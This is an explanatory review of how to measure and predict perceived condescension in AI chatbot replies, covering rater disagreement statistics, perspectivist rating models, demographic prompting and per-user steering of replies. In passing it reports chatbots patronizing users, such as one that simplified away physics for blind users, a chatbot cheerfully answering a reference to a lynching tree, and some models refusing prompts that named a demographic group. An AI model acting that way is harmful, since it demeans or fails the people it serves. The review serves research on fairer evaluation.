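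Such a minority may well exist. Validation was one of the techniques the researchers looked for in the replies, and their examples of it include "You're not overreacting", which is much like "you're not broken". All three models used validation in at least 90% of their replies. The raters each read no more than eight replies, all written to strangers, and the researchers suggest that the pattern becomes noticeable only after several interactions. The replies could therefore have a high average rating for empathy even if some regular users find the same technique patronizing.

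### Averages that hide a divided audience

Suppose that everyone rates one reply 2 out of 5 for condescension, and that three-quarters of people rate another reply 1 while the remaining quarter rate it 5. Both replies average 2:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

Yet the first reply mildly bothers everybody at most, while the second strikes one reader in four as extremely condescending.

The variance does separate them, since it is 0 for the first reply and 3 for the second. But variance doesn't show whether people fall into opposing camps or are spread out along the scale. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an opposition index for this purpose:

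index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

On a five-point scale, "low" is the share of ratings in the bottom two categories, "high" is the share in the top two, and "middle" is the share in the third. The index is 0 when either the low or the high share is 0, and 1 when ratings split evenly between low and high. It is 0 for the reply that everyone rates 2, and 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 for the reply that divides raters.

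One weakness of the index is that an even spread of raters over all five categories gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is higher than the value for the reply that divides people into two clear groups. The index depends mostly on how evenly the ratings are balanced between the two ends, so it can understate how strongly a minority objects. A simple chart of the ratings would be more informative for any reply that a developer cares about.

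Developers can't yet rely on models to predict which replies will divide people. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict disagreement from the text alone in three datasets on offensive language, hate speech and toxicity. The best correlations between predicted and actual variance were 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31, and the models tended to underestimate disagreement about the texts that divided people most. Patronizing replies are usually subtler than hate speech, so disagreement about them could be even harder to predict.

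### Reporting the share of people who object

For a developer, the most useful single number is often the share of people who find a reply demeaning. It is easy to interpret, and it distinguishes the two replies above, which 0% and 25% of raters scored 4 or 5. Researchers should fix the cutoff before they see the ratings, or ask a yes-or-no question, because lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 can change the share considerably.

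One DICES-350 conversation shows how to report such a number. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait for them to return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. The share who found it unsafe is 59%. For a share p and n raters, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

which is 9 or 10 percentage points here. The report would read: 59% of 104 raters found the reply unsafe (95% interval, 49% to 68%). It should also say what happened to the unsure answers, since leaving them out would raise the share to 64%.

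That interval accounts only for chance in which raters were chosen. The pool may still not represent the people who use the chatbot. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters found this reply unsafe. If these figures held generally, the share would be 53% in an audience split evenly between White and Black readers, and 39% in one that was 90% White and 10% Black. Researchers should therefore weight the ratings to match the users they care about, or report groups separately.

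Reporting groups separately makes each estimate less precise. The interval for White raters runs from about 20% to 55%, and the interval for Black raters from about 49% to 84%. The gap between them could be anywhere from 7 to 60 points. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so the gap is probably larger than in a typical conversation.

The next table shows how the interval narrows as the panel grows, if 30% of raters find a reply demeaning. It uses the Wilson method, which works better than the formula above for small panels.

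| Raters | Raters who object | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% |
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |

Researchers need about four times as many raters to halve the width of the interval. With ten raters, they can't reliably distinguish a reply that 10% of readers dislike from one that 50% dislike. Finding no objections is also weak evidence, because if 14% of readers would object to a reply, there is still about a 5% chance that none of 20 raters will.

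Evaluators usually care more about a model's overall record than about one reply. Judging many replies can't make up for having few raters, because the same harsh or lenient people judge every reply. Suppose the share of replies that each person finds demeaning varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Ten raters would then leave a margin of error of about 9 points on the model's overall share, even if they judged a million replies. With 100 raters, the margin would fall to about 3 points. Homan and colleagues recommend that researchers on a tight budget recruit more raters for each conversation and give each rater fewer conversations.

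Comparing two models is easier than measuring one. If the same people rate both, their severity affects both results equally and cancels out when the results are compared. Ten raters might be enough to show that a new model talks down to people less often than the old one, but they are far too few to estimate how often either does it. The comparison could still be misleading if people differ in which model they prefer, since a group of ten might happen to include too many who favor one style.

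A precise estimate that 30% of raters object to a reply doesn't show whether the same people object every time they see it or everyone objects 30% of the time, depending on their mood. If each rater were asked twice, 30% would object both times in the first case, but only 9% would in the second. A company would have a reason to adapt the reply to particular users only in the first case.

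## Predicting how one person will rate a text

If the same people object to a reply every time they see it, a model might predict who will object. A perspectivist model takes a text and information about a rater, and predicts that person's rating instead of one label for everybody. Researchers have tested such models mostly on toxicity, offensiveness, hate speech and irony. None of the tests described here used ratings of condescension in AI replies, so the results can at best suggest what might work there.

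### How the models work

The most direct design gives each rater a separate output. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) does this with BERT, which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. A small layer for each rater then uses those numbers to predict that rater's yes or no. Each rating used in training adjusts both the rater's own layer and the shared part of the model, so one person's ratings can improve the predictions for everyone else.

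Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labeled for hate speech, with about three raters per post. The shared design reached an F1 of 63.2 for individual labels, compared with 60.9 for 18 separate models, and it trained in 22 minutes instead of 158. The majority of its predicted labels also matched the raters' majority label better than the output of a model trained on majority labels did (59.5 against 57.3). But they don't report how well the majority-label model predicted individual raters' labels, so it's unclear how much distinguishing between raters improved the individual predictions.

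An output trained on one rater's labels learns little if that rater provides few of them. In a second dataset, about emotions in Reddit posts, raters found fear in only 1.6% of posts on average. Someone who labeled 100 posts would supply one or two examples of fear, and some raters supplied no positive examples of an emotion. With all 82 raters, the per-rater design beat the majority-label model on two of six emotions. With only the 53 raters who had labeled more than 1,000 posts, it beat it on four, but the ranges of scores largely overlapped, and hardly any chatbot user would rate that many replies.

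Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, borrowed a design from film recommendation services that needs less data from each person. It represents each rater by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. People who react alike tend to end up with similar embeddings. A prediction takes three steps:

1. A language model converts the text into its own embedding.
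2. The system looks up the embedding of the rater, and those of the rater's groups, such as gender and political affiliation.
3. A network combines all of these into a predicted rating.

The data were 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Predictions from the text alone were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the rater's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity reduced it to 0.61, so groups accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

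Developers can then choose a "jury", such as six liberals and six conservatives. The system predicts the ratings of 12 matching raters, repeats this with other matching raters, and reports the median verdict. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, its predicted averages were off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the text-only model. Averages are easier to predict than individual ratings because some errors cancel out.

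Demographic descriptions can also help determine which part of a model makes the prediction. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) trained a set of small networks called experts. For each rating, a gate uses the text, the rater's embedding and the rater's demographics to select the two or three most suitable experts, then combines their predictions. This model outperformed the others tested for every demographic group on the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used. On the DICES safety ratings, where demographics were less predictive, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

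The simplest design puts information about the rater into a language model's prompt, such as a demographic persona, a written profile, or examples of the person's past ratings. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave models past ratings from each rater, had them predict that rater's next rating, and then combined these predictions into a distribution.

| Design | What the model knows about a rater | What it can do for a new rater |
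|---|---|---|
| Separate output | Past ratings | Nothing until there are enough ratings to train an output |
| Rater embedding | Past ratings, often with groups | Use the groups, or a default embedding |
| Demographic description | Groups only | Predict at once, but identically for everyone with the same description |
| Past ratings in a prompt | A sample of past ratings | Predict after a few ratings, without retraining |

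*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group, a compromise between predicting one label for everyone and predicting a separate rating for each person. It reports better results than either majority voting or modeling every rater, with less training. For condescension, one group might consist of people who dislike reassurance and another of people who dislike pedantry, if such groups exist.

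### Scoring the predictions

In the earlier example, 75 out of 100 people rate a reply 1 for condescension and 25 rate it 5. The next table shows scores for four predictions of these ratings. "Distance between distributions", also called the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, is the average number of points by which the predicted ratings would have to move to match the observed ones, regardless of who gave which rating. "Error per rating" compares each person's predicted rating with their actual rating.

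| Prediction | Error in the average | Distance between distributions | Error per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everyone rates 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 people rate 5, but all the wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 25 people rate 5, and all the right ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who only needs to know how many people object could use the third prediction, even though it has the highest error per rating. The prediction "everyone rates 1" has the lowest error but misses every person who objects. Researchers who predict individual ratings should calculate the error separately for each rater and report what share of the objectors the model identified.

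The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks, a series of contests that began in 2021, now score systems on predicting both the distribution of ratings for each text and each rater's answer. The 2023 edition covered topics such as misogyny and hate speech. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams predicted judgments about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference. The same system came first overall at predicting distributions and at predicting individual answers.

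| | Individual irony labels predicted wrongly | Average error in individual sarcasm ratings (1 to 6) | Average error in the share who saw irony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 28.9% | 0.8 points | 21 percentage points |
| Most common answer in the training data | 31.6% | 1.2 points | 26 percentage points |
| Random guess | 49.9% | 1.8 points | 34 percentage points |

The last two columns convert the published scores into more familiar units. The best system did clearly better than guessing on sarcasm, but only slightly better on individual judgments of irony. Part of the 21-point error comes from the small number of raters, about five per text. If 30% of all possible raters would see irony in a text, the share among five raters would differ from 30% by about 17 points on average, so even a perfect forecast for the whole population would look quite inaccurate.

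The winning system put as many of a rater's past ratings into the prompt as would fit. Those examples improved its predictions a lot, while demographic information made almost no difference. Knowing raters' nationality and ethnicity did help one team that used a smaller model. The three best systems in the distribution task all predicted individual raters first and then added up the results. Individual predictions can therefore be useful even to someone who only wants the distribution.

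Always guessing the most common answer is a weak baseline. A better one would add the rater's usual severity to a text-only model's prediction. If the text-only model predicts an average rating of 2.5 for a new reply, and Ben usually rates replies one point higher than other people do, the baseline predicts 3.5 for Ben. A perspectivist model has to be more accurate than this baseline to show that it captures something about how Ben reads particular texts. Gordon and colleagues didn't include such a baseline, so some of the drop in error from 0.81 to 0.61 may just reflect raters' severity.

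Lowmanstone and colleagues compared trained models with two simple baselines, the rater's average rating and the text's average rating. Most types of model did better than these overall, but on some datasets the text's average beat everything else. They tested the two averages separately, not added together. The text's average can be calculated only after other people have rated the text, so it can't be used for a reply that a chatbot has just written.

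### When demographic information helps

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for the mixed results on demographics. Using DICES and two other datasets, they had models predict whether each rater would find a text offensive. In one version, the model saw only the text. A second version added the rater's demographic profile, and a third also required the model to reason about how someone with that profile might react.

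| Nine prompted models, average score | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels: balanced accuracy | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Group averages: correlation | 0.269 | 0.295 | 0.301 |
| Population averages: correlation | 0.434 | 0.526 | 0.543 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive labels, so guessing would score 0.5. The profiles barely improved predictions for individuals, but they did improve predictions for groups, and most of all for the whole population. Wang and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Personal differences that demographics can't explain have a variance of σ² for one rater but only σ²/n in the average of n raters, while differences tied to demographics remain. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people who rated the same text.

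Part of the improvement in the population estimates may have come from prompting the models to account for differences between people, rather than from the content of the profiles. When the models saw only the text, they estimated that fewer than 10% of people would find it offensive for 37.1% of texts. With profiles and reasoning, this fell to 25.6%, compared with a true figure of 16.8%. Giving the models randomly shuffled profiles would show how much of the improvement depends on having the correct profiles.

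Those direct estimates were also more accurate than adding up the models' yes-or-no predictions for individuals. This finding seems to conflict with the Learning With Disagreements results, but the winning systems there had each rater's past ratings. A developer who has only demographic profiles should probably ask a model for the share of people who would object, instead of having it imitate each person.

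Naming only a person's demographic group in the prompt is an unreliable way to predict their ratings. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine models rate emails for politeness and Reddit comments for offensiveness. With no group named, the models' ratings were closer to those of White people than to those of Black or Asian people. Adding "Black" to the prompt helped GPT-3.5 predict Black raters' views on offensiveness but made no difference for GPT-4. On politeness, it made both models' predictions worse. These models are old, and some refused many prompts that named a group.

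Xu and colleagues also tested persona prompts, using fuller demographic profiles and newer models. For each dataset, the next table compares the most accurate of their four models with a baseline that gives every text the dataset's average rating.

| Average error in points | Best persona-prompted model | Dataset average |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Safety (1 to 3 scale) | 0.49 | 0.83 |
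| Politeness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| How doctors talk to patients | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The models did worse than a constant guess on politeness and doctors' communication, which are probably the closest of the five to condescension. They could still have ranked the texts reasonably well while using the scale differently from people. Xu and colleagues then used persona-prompted ratings as extra training data for their expert model. This helped most on offensiveness and safety, but brought no clear benefit on politeness and none on the doctors' conversations, where people's own experience of health care presumably matters a lot.

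In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) tested several kinds of prompt for predicting whether members of a group would find a text offensive, using eight combinations of race and gender. One kind included a profile of the group's values, which a language model wrote after reading 14 texts that members had labeled. No prompt was best for every model and group, and a small classifier that combined the answers to four prompts did better than any one of them. Persona prompts made models more likely to call texts inoffensive. They generally improved predictions, but not for Hispanic women, who had called the largest share of texts offensive (65%). Since each profile described a group, the study doesn't show whether a profile of one person's values would help.

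### What a few ratings can show

Most people would rate only a few replies, so their averages would be unstable. Suppose Ana rates two replies an average of 1.5 points higher than other people do. She may be a severe rater in general, or those two replies may just have annoyed her.

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting Ana's two ratings completely and assuming that she is like everyone else. It moves her observed deviation toward zero by an amount that depends on how much data there is:

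estimate = n / (n + k) × observed deviation

Here n is the number of ratings, and k is the noise variance divided by the variance between people. In this formula, noise means everything that makes Ana's deviation differ from one rating to the next, including her reactions to particular replies. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the variance between people's true severities is 0.5, so k is 2. For Ana,

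estimate = 2 / (2 + 2) × 1.5 = 0.75

The weight is one half because averaging two ratings reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.5, which equals the variance between people. Half of the variation in observed deviations therefore comes from real differences between people, and the rest is noise.

| Ratings from the same person, all averaging +1.5 | Weight | Estimated severity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
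| 1 | 33% | +0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | +0.75 |
| 5 | 71% | +1.07 |
| 10 | 83% | +1.25 |
| 50 | 96% | +1.44 |

If severities and noise are both normally distributed, Ana's true severity has a 95% chance of lying between about −0.2 and +1.7, so she could still be an ordinary rater. Partial pooling reduces the average error across many raters, but it underestimates how far unusual raters are from the average. Someone whose true severity is +1.5 would get an estimate of +0.75 on average after two ratings.

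The value of k depends on the kind of judgment. The variance estimates for DICES in the previous section, 28% for severity and 40% for interaction and noise combined, give a k of about 1.4. A single rating would then have a weight of 41%, and ten ratings 87%. These figures are for safety ratings, and nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for condescension.

Learning that someone dislikes a particular style takes more ratings than learning how harshly they rate overall. To find out whether Ana minds reassurance, researchers would compare her average rating of replies with reassurance to her average rating of replies without it, and both averages contain noise. Suppose each rating has a noise variance of 1, and sensitivity to reassurance has a variance of 0.25 across people. If Ana rates n replies of each kind, researchers would multiply the amount by which her gap exceeds other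 people's by n/(n + k), where k is 2 × 1 / 0.25, or 8. With two replies of each kind, a gap 1.5 points larger than other people's would yield an estimate of only +0.3.

If people like Ana average 0.2 points above everyone else, researchers can use that difference as their first estimate for Ana, then move toward her own ratings as these accumulate. Combining rater embeddings with group embeddings works in a similar way, though without an explicit formula. Gordon and colleagues warn that a model with little data on a person can borrow too much from other people. A demographic starting point will usually be a small correction because demographics explain so little, and a short questionnaire about sensitivity to slights might be a better starting point.

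### People who are hard to predict

Models predict ratings less accurately for people who often disagree with others. Lowmanstone and colleagues estimated that, within a dataset, a model's squared error was higher by 2.5% of the squared range of the scale for a rater who disagreed with others one standard deviation more than average. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is an increase of 0.4 in squared error, which would raise a typical error of one point to about 1.2 points.

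Some people whose ratings models predict poorly may have consistent but unusual views, which models miss because they rely on patterns shared by many raters. Others may have clicked carelessly, which no model could predict. If unusual views are the main reason for the poor predictions, models may be least accurate for the people who find a popular style demeaning.

The number of ratings from a person had no significant effect on prediction accuracy. This is only weak evidence that two ratings are as good as 50, and so only weak evidence against partial pooling. The study compared different people within a dataset, and people who rate a lot may differ in other ways. It didn't remove some of a person's ratings and check whether the predictions got worse. A well-designed model may also fall back on other people's ratings when it has few from one person, which would reduce the loss of accuracy.

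### Predicting disagreement from the text alone

A developer may only need to know which replies will divide people, and a model might be able to predict that without any information about the raters. Zhang and Çöltekin's models did this moderately well. They compared predicting the variance of the ratings directly with predicting the full distribution and calculating the variance from it. The two methods performed about equally well, but a predicted distribution also shows whether people are likely to split into two camps.

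For texts with an observed opposition index close to 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. Such texts were rare in the training data, and the disagreement may come from the raters rather than the text. Many texts had only four or five raters, so chance also made some of them look more divisive than they were.

On the toxicity data, the study's models predicted whether raters would disagree at all about a comment with an F1 of about 0.92, but this score means very little. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of those comments, so a model that always predicted disagreement would score about the same.

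Knowing who the raters are may not help much in predicting how much they will disagree. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict disagreement about the Gab posts from the text alone, and its predictions correlated with actual disagreement at 0.47. The spread of predictions from their model with 18 separate outputs correlated about equally well. Even a moderately accurate prediction could help a developer decide which replies need 50 raters and which need only five.

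### Datasets on politeness and respect

Several datasets used to test perspectivist models cover politeness. POPQUORN, which Sun and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used, includes 3,718 emails that 506 Americans rated for politeness, with about seven ratings per email. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 for politeness, compared with 0.29 for offensiveness in the same collection. One of Lowmanstone and colleagues' 46 datasets also covers politeness. Politeness ratings are a poor substitute for condescension ratings because a condescending text can be perfectly polite.

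Xu and colleagues' doctor–patient data come closer to measuring perceived condescension. They hired 594 people to read excerpts from 71 real conversations about prostate cancer, imagine being the patient, and rate nine qualities of the doctor from 1 to 5. One was respect, and another was how far the doctor "thinks you understand the situation". A low score on the second is very close to perceived condescension. Raters disagreed about both qualities, with an alpha of 0.33 for respect and 0.31 for understanding.

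Cronbach's alpha across the nine ratings was 0.958, which implies an average correlation of about 0.72 between any two. Doctors who are good at one of these things may be good at all of them, or people may base all nine ratings on one general impression. Either way, respect and condescension would be harder to separate here than in the ChatGPT dialect study. The prediction results also don't cover respect or understanding, because the models predicted only a combined score for being informative, supportive and encouraging.

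The dialect study covers condescension in AI replies, but it has too few ratings per person and per reply to test individual predictions well. None of the datasets in the other studies covers condescension in AI replies.

A suitable dataset might have 300 people each rate 40 chatbot replies for condescension, half of them with added reassurance, and rate ten of the replies again later. The test should also include people who are absent from the model's training data. All the raters in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements test data also appeared in the training data, as did most raters in four of Xu and colleagues' five datasets. For each new person, researchers could measure the model's error given zero, two and ten of that person's ratings, and compare it each time with the error of the baseline that uses only the text and the person's average.

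## Adjusting a model's replies to each user's sensitivity

A developer who could predict that Ana minds reassurance could have the model leave it out of its replies to her. Nobody seems to have tested this for condescension, but in *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) estimated how sensitive individual people are to six kinds of toxic language and then steered a model's replies to suit each person.

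### Profiles from PRISM

The Delft researchers took their data from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 68,371 rated replies, or about 46 per person.

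PRISM has an advantage over most of the datasets described so far, because people rated replies to their own messages. But each rating covers everything about a reply, so a low one may mean the reply was wrong, dull or evasive, not that the user felt insulted or patronized. Kirk and colleagues also warn that slider ratings are hard to compare between people, and that some participants may have favored an offensive model because it was more fun to talk to.

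### A formula for sensitivity

The Delft team used Perspective, the automatic toxicity detector, to score PRISM replies from 0 to 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. For each category, they calculated a user's sensitivity as an average of these scores that gives more weight to replies the user disliked:

dislike = 1 − rating / 100

sensitivity = sum of (dislike × toxicity score) / sum of dislikes

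The formula has a serious flaw, which the next table shows with three invented users who each rated two replies.

| User | Toxicity of the replies | Ratings | Sensitivity | Plain average toxicity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about toxicity | 0.5 and 0.7 | 50 and 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Dislikes toxicity | 0.1 and 0.5 | 90 and 10 | 0.46 | 0.30 | +0.16 |
| Likes toxicity | 0.5 and 0.7 | 10 and 90 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.08 |

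The user who dislikes toxicity gets the lowest sensitivity score of the three because that person happened to get milder replies from the models. Even the user who prefers the more toxic reply scores higher. Subtracting the plain average toxicity of the replies each user saw from that user's score would rank the three correctly. The adjusted score is zero whenever a user's ratings have no linear relationship with toxicity, regardless of which replies they saw.

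This flaw probably matters because users' own messages influence the replies they are shown. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that the PRISM models tended to answer toxic messages with more toxic replies, and that people who wrote such messages rated toxic replies higher than other people did. The formula could therefore label some of the most tolerant users as the most sensitive. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles may reflect exposure to toxic content, or the detector's biases, as much as real sensitivity.

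The six categories don't include condescension, and a polite sentence such as "you're not broken" would probably score low on all of them. A condescension profile would need a different detector or, better, direct reports from users about whether a reply talked down to them.

Stored profiles also depend on the detector staying the same. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, describe how Google's Jigsaw unit retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. A user's sensitivity score could similarly change even if the user hadn't. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026, and nobody will be able to recalculate these profiles with the original tool after that.

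### Seven ways to steer a reply

Diaconescu and colleagues compared seven ways of adjusting the replies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, without retraining it. The methods act before, during or after the model writes its reply.

Before the model replies, URIAL adds a general safety instruction to the user's message, along with three examples for the category to which that user is most sensitive, such as insults. The method works with any chatbot because it only changes the prompt, but the model may ignore the added text or apply it too broadly.

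Classifier-guided decoding (CGD) acts while the model is writing. Language models write in small pieces called tokens, and give every possible next token a score. CGD takes the highest-scoring candidates, uses another toxicity detector to judge how the text would read with each one added, and adjusts the scores:

new score = original score − strength × sum over six categories of (user's sensitivity × toxicity)

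The model then continues with the candidate with the highest new score. An insulting word loses more points for a user with a high insult score than for a user with a low one.

In candidate re-ranking (CRR), the model writes eight complete replies, and the method then picks the one whose toxicity best fits the user's profile. It can't help if all eight are unsuitable. Less sensitive users get higher toxicity targets. For insults, a user who is more sensitive than 80% of people gets a target at the 20th percentile, while one who is more sensitive than only 20% gets a target at the 80th. CRR gives little weight to categories in which a user's sensitivity is low, but it still counts a mild reply as a slightly worse match for that user. A condescension version built the same way would favor somewhat more patronizing replies for people who had never objected to them.

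The researchers tested the methods on 200 PRISM prompts, repeating each test three times. They compared the toxicity of each new reply with that of the one the user had rated highest, and averaged the differences over the six categories. The table shows how much each method reduced this average difference relative to the unadjusted model.

| Method | When it acts | What it does | Reduction in distance | Fit with the user's own profile |
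|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | Before | Adds instructions and examples | 47.4% | Near chance |
| PBPO | Before | Rewrites the user's prompt | 28.4% | Near chance |
| PCAA | During | Shifts the model's internal activity | 34.6% | Better |
| CGD | During | Penalizes toxic continuations | 33.6% | Better |
| EADS | During | Steers toward a desirable style and away from a toxic one | 28.9% | Near chance |
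| CRR-L1 | After | Picks one of eight replies | 31.2% | Better |
| CRR-M | After | The same, with a different measure of fit | 28.5% | Better |

Apart from URIAL's lead, the differences in distance between methods are small and uncertain. Most methods' results varied by several percentage points between repetitions, and EADS reduced the distance by only 2% in a tuning run but by 28.9% in a later run at the same setting.

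URIAL also lowered the model's accuracy on a test of academic knowledge more than any other method. That would be a serious drawback when trying to reduce condescension, since a gentler but less informative reply may seem more patronizing.

### Closer to the target without being personalized

URIAL had the best result for distance but was among the worst at fitting each user's own profile. This can happen because the target in the distance test is a reply the user liked, and those are mostly mild. In the invented example below, one user is mainly sensitive to insults and the other to threats, yet both have a favorite reply that scores 0.10 for insults and 0.10 for threats.

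| Reply | Insult score | Threat score | Average distance from the favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Softened in the same way for both users | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Adjusted for the user who minds insults | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Adjusted for the user who minds threats | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Softening every reply in the same way reduces the distance by 75%, even though it ignores the differences between the two people. Adjusting replies to each user reduces it by 50%.

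Diaconescu and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of personalization. For each user, they calculated how much a method had lowered each of the six toxicity scores, and subtracted the average reduction across all users. They also subtracted the average sensitivity scores from each user's own. They compared the two patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They then assigned the sensitivity profiles to users at random and repeated the comparison. If a method's reductions fit other people's profiles as well as they fit the user's own, the method isn't adapting to individuals.

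Subtracting the average removes any effect a method has on all users alike, which in the example is the entire effect of uniform softening. Much of URIAL's improvement probably came from its shared safety instruction, which also applies to every user.

Passing this test shows only that a method follows the profiles. If a profile mostly reflects what a user was shown, CGD could follow it closely without producing replies that suit the user any better. No one in the study rated the adjusted replies.

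A user's favorite reply is also an imperfect target. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that toxicity lowered a reply's rating on average but made the reply more likely to be the user's favorite. Their coefficients imply that a 0.1 increase in the toxicity score lowers the rating by about 6% and raises the odds of being the favorite by about 8%. The paper gives 4.8% and 10.7%, based on a rougher conversion. The choice of target therefore affects whether a system learns to avoid toxicity or to sometimes produce it.

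### The case for modeling individuals

The main argument for modeling individuals is that perceived condescension is, by definition, one person's impression. A model of a particular user predicts that impression directly, while the average of other people's ratings is at best indirect evidence of how that user will react.

Averages can also favor the majority at the expense of minorities. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 people, with each panel choosing one of the 21 models for everybody. In the United States, all-White panels tended to choose models with higher average ratings across the whole sample than those chosen by representative panels, but non-White participants were worse off.

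Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among up to four models. This figure overstates how much tastes differ, since people asked different questions and a good model sometimes writes a poor reply. But the researchers also found differences between people who had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

Whether these differences justify adjusting replies depends on how accurately a system can predict them. Suppose 70 of 100 users like a reassuring opening and 30 find it demeaning. Giving it to everyone is a mistake for 30 users. If leaving it out for someone who likes it is just as bad as including it for someone who finds it demeaning, individual predictions reduce the number of mistakes only if they are right more than 70% of the time. On irony in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest, the best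 system beat the simplest baseline by a small margin. The same improvement here would prevent mistakes for about three users in 100.

Personalization can be more valuable when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose 70 of 100 users want comfort, the other 30 would feel talked down to, and being talked down to is three times as bad as missing out on welcome comfort. If missing out counts as one point of harm, reassuring everyone causes 90 points and reassuring no one causes 70. A system that correctly identifies 80% of each group would withhold comfort from 14 people who wanted it and patronize six, for a total of 14 + 3 × 6 = 32 points.

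### Objections and replies

Most people rate few replies, and many of those ratings say little about their tastes. *PEARL* (2026), a study of personalized reply selection, describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user IDs, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate replies. The study required four candidates with clearly different ratings, which left only 5,011 of about 27,000 exchanges, or just over three per participant. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also notes that each PRISM user has relatively few conversations.

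A system doesn't have to learn each user's preferences from scratch. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a model in which users share nearly all the parameters. The shared part learns from everyone which features of a reply matter, and each user has only a short list of weights for those features. For condescension, the features might include unrequested reassurance, oversimplification and pedantic correction, so the system would need to learn three numbers per user instead of thousands. This makes the problem smaller, but even with partial pooling, one preference takes many ratings to estimate well.

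Users rate only the replies they see. If the system infers from two bad ratings that a user dislikes reassurance, it will stop offering it, and the user's later ratings can't show that the inference was wrong. To find out, the system would have to offer reassurance occasionally or ask the user.

A record of what makes someone feel belittled could help anyone who wanted to manipulate or hurt them. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), which discusses the benefits and risks of personalized language models, notes that personalization always requires personal data and may encourage people to disclose more. Learning the weights on the user's device would reduce the risk, and the reward-feature design allows this because the personal part is small. But if the replies are generated on the company's servers, the weights or something derived from them would still have to be sent there. Keeping only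 three weights and deleting the conversations they were learned from would at least expose less.

A system that has little information about a user may stereotype them based on their group. This is especially risky because assumptions about a group are a common source of condescension. A system meant to prevent condescension could infer that blind users prefer simpler explanations and then cut out the physics, as one model did in Upadhyay and colleagues' study.

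Developers can reduce this risk by using each person's own ratings instead of demographic information. They would probably lose little accuracy, since demographics did little to improve predictions for individuals in the studies of offensiveness. But a system that compares users with similar ratings may still end up grouping them by demographics, so developers should check whether it gives some groups simpler or less complete answers.

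Adjusting replies to each user also requires someone to correct the system, and *Personalisation within bounds* warns that this work could fall on people the technology already serves badly. The users whom chatbots patronize most often would have to supply the most corrections, so developers should still improve the default replies.

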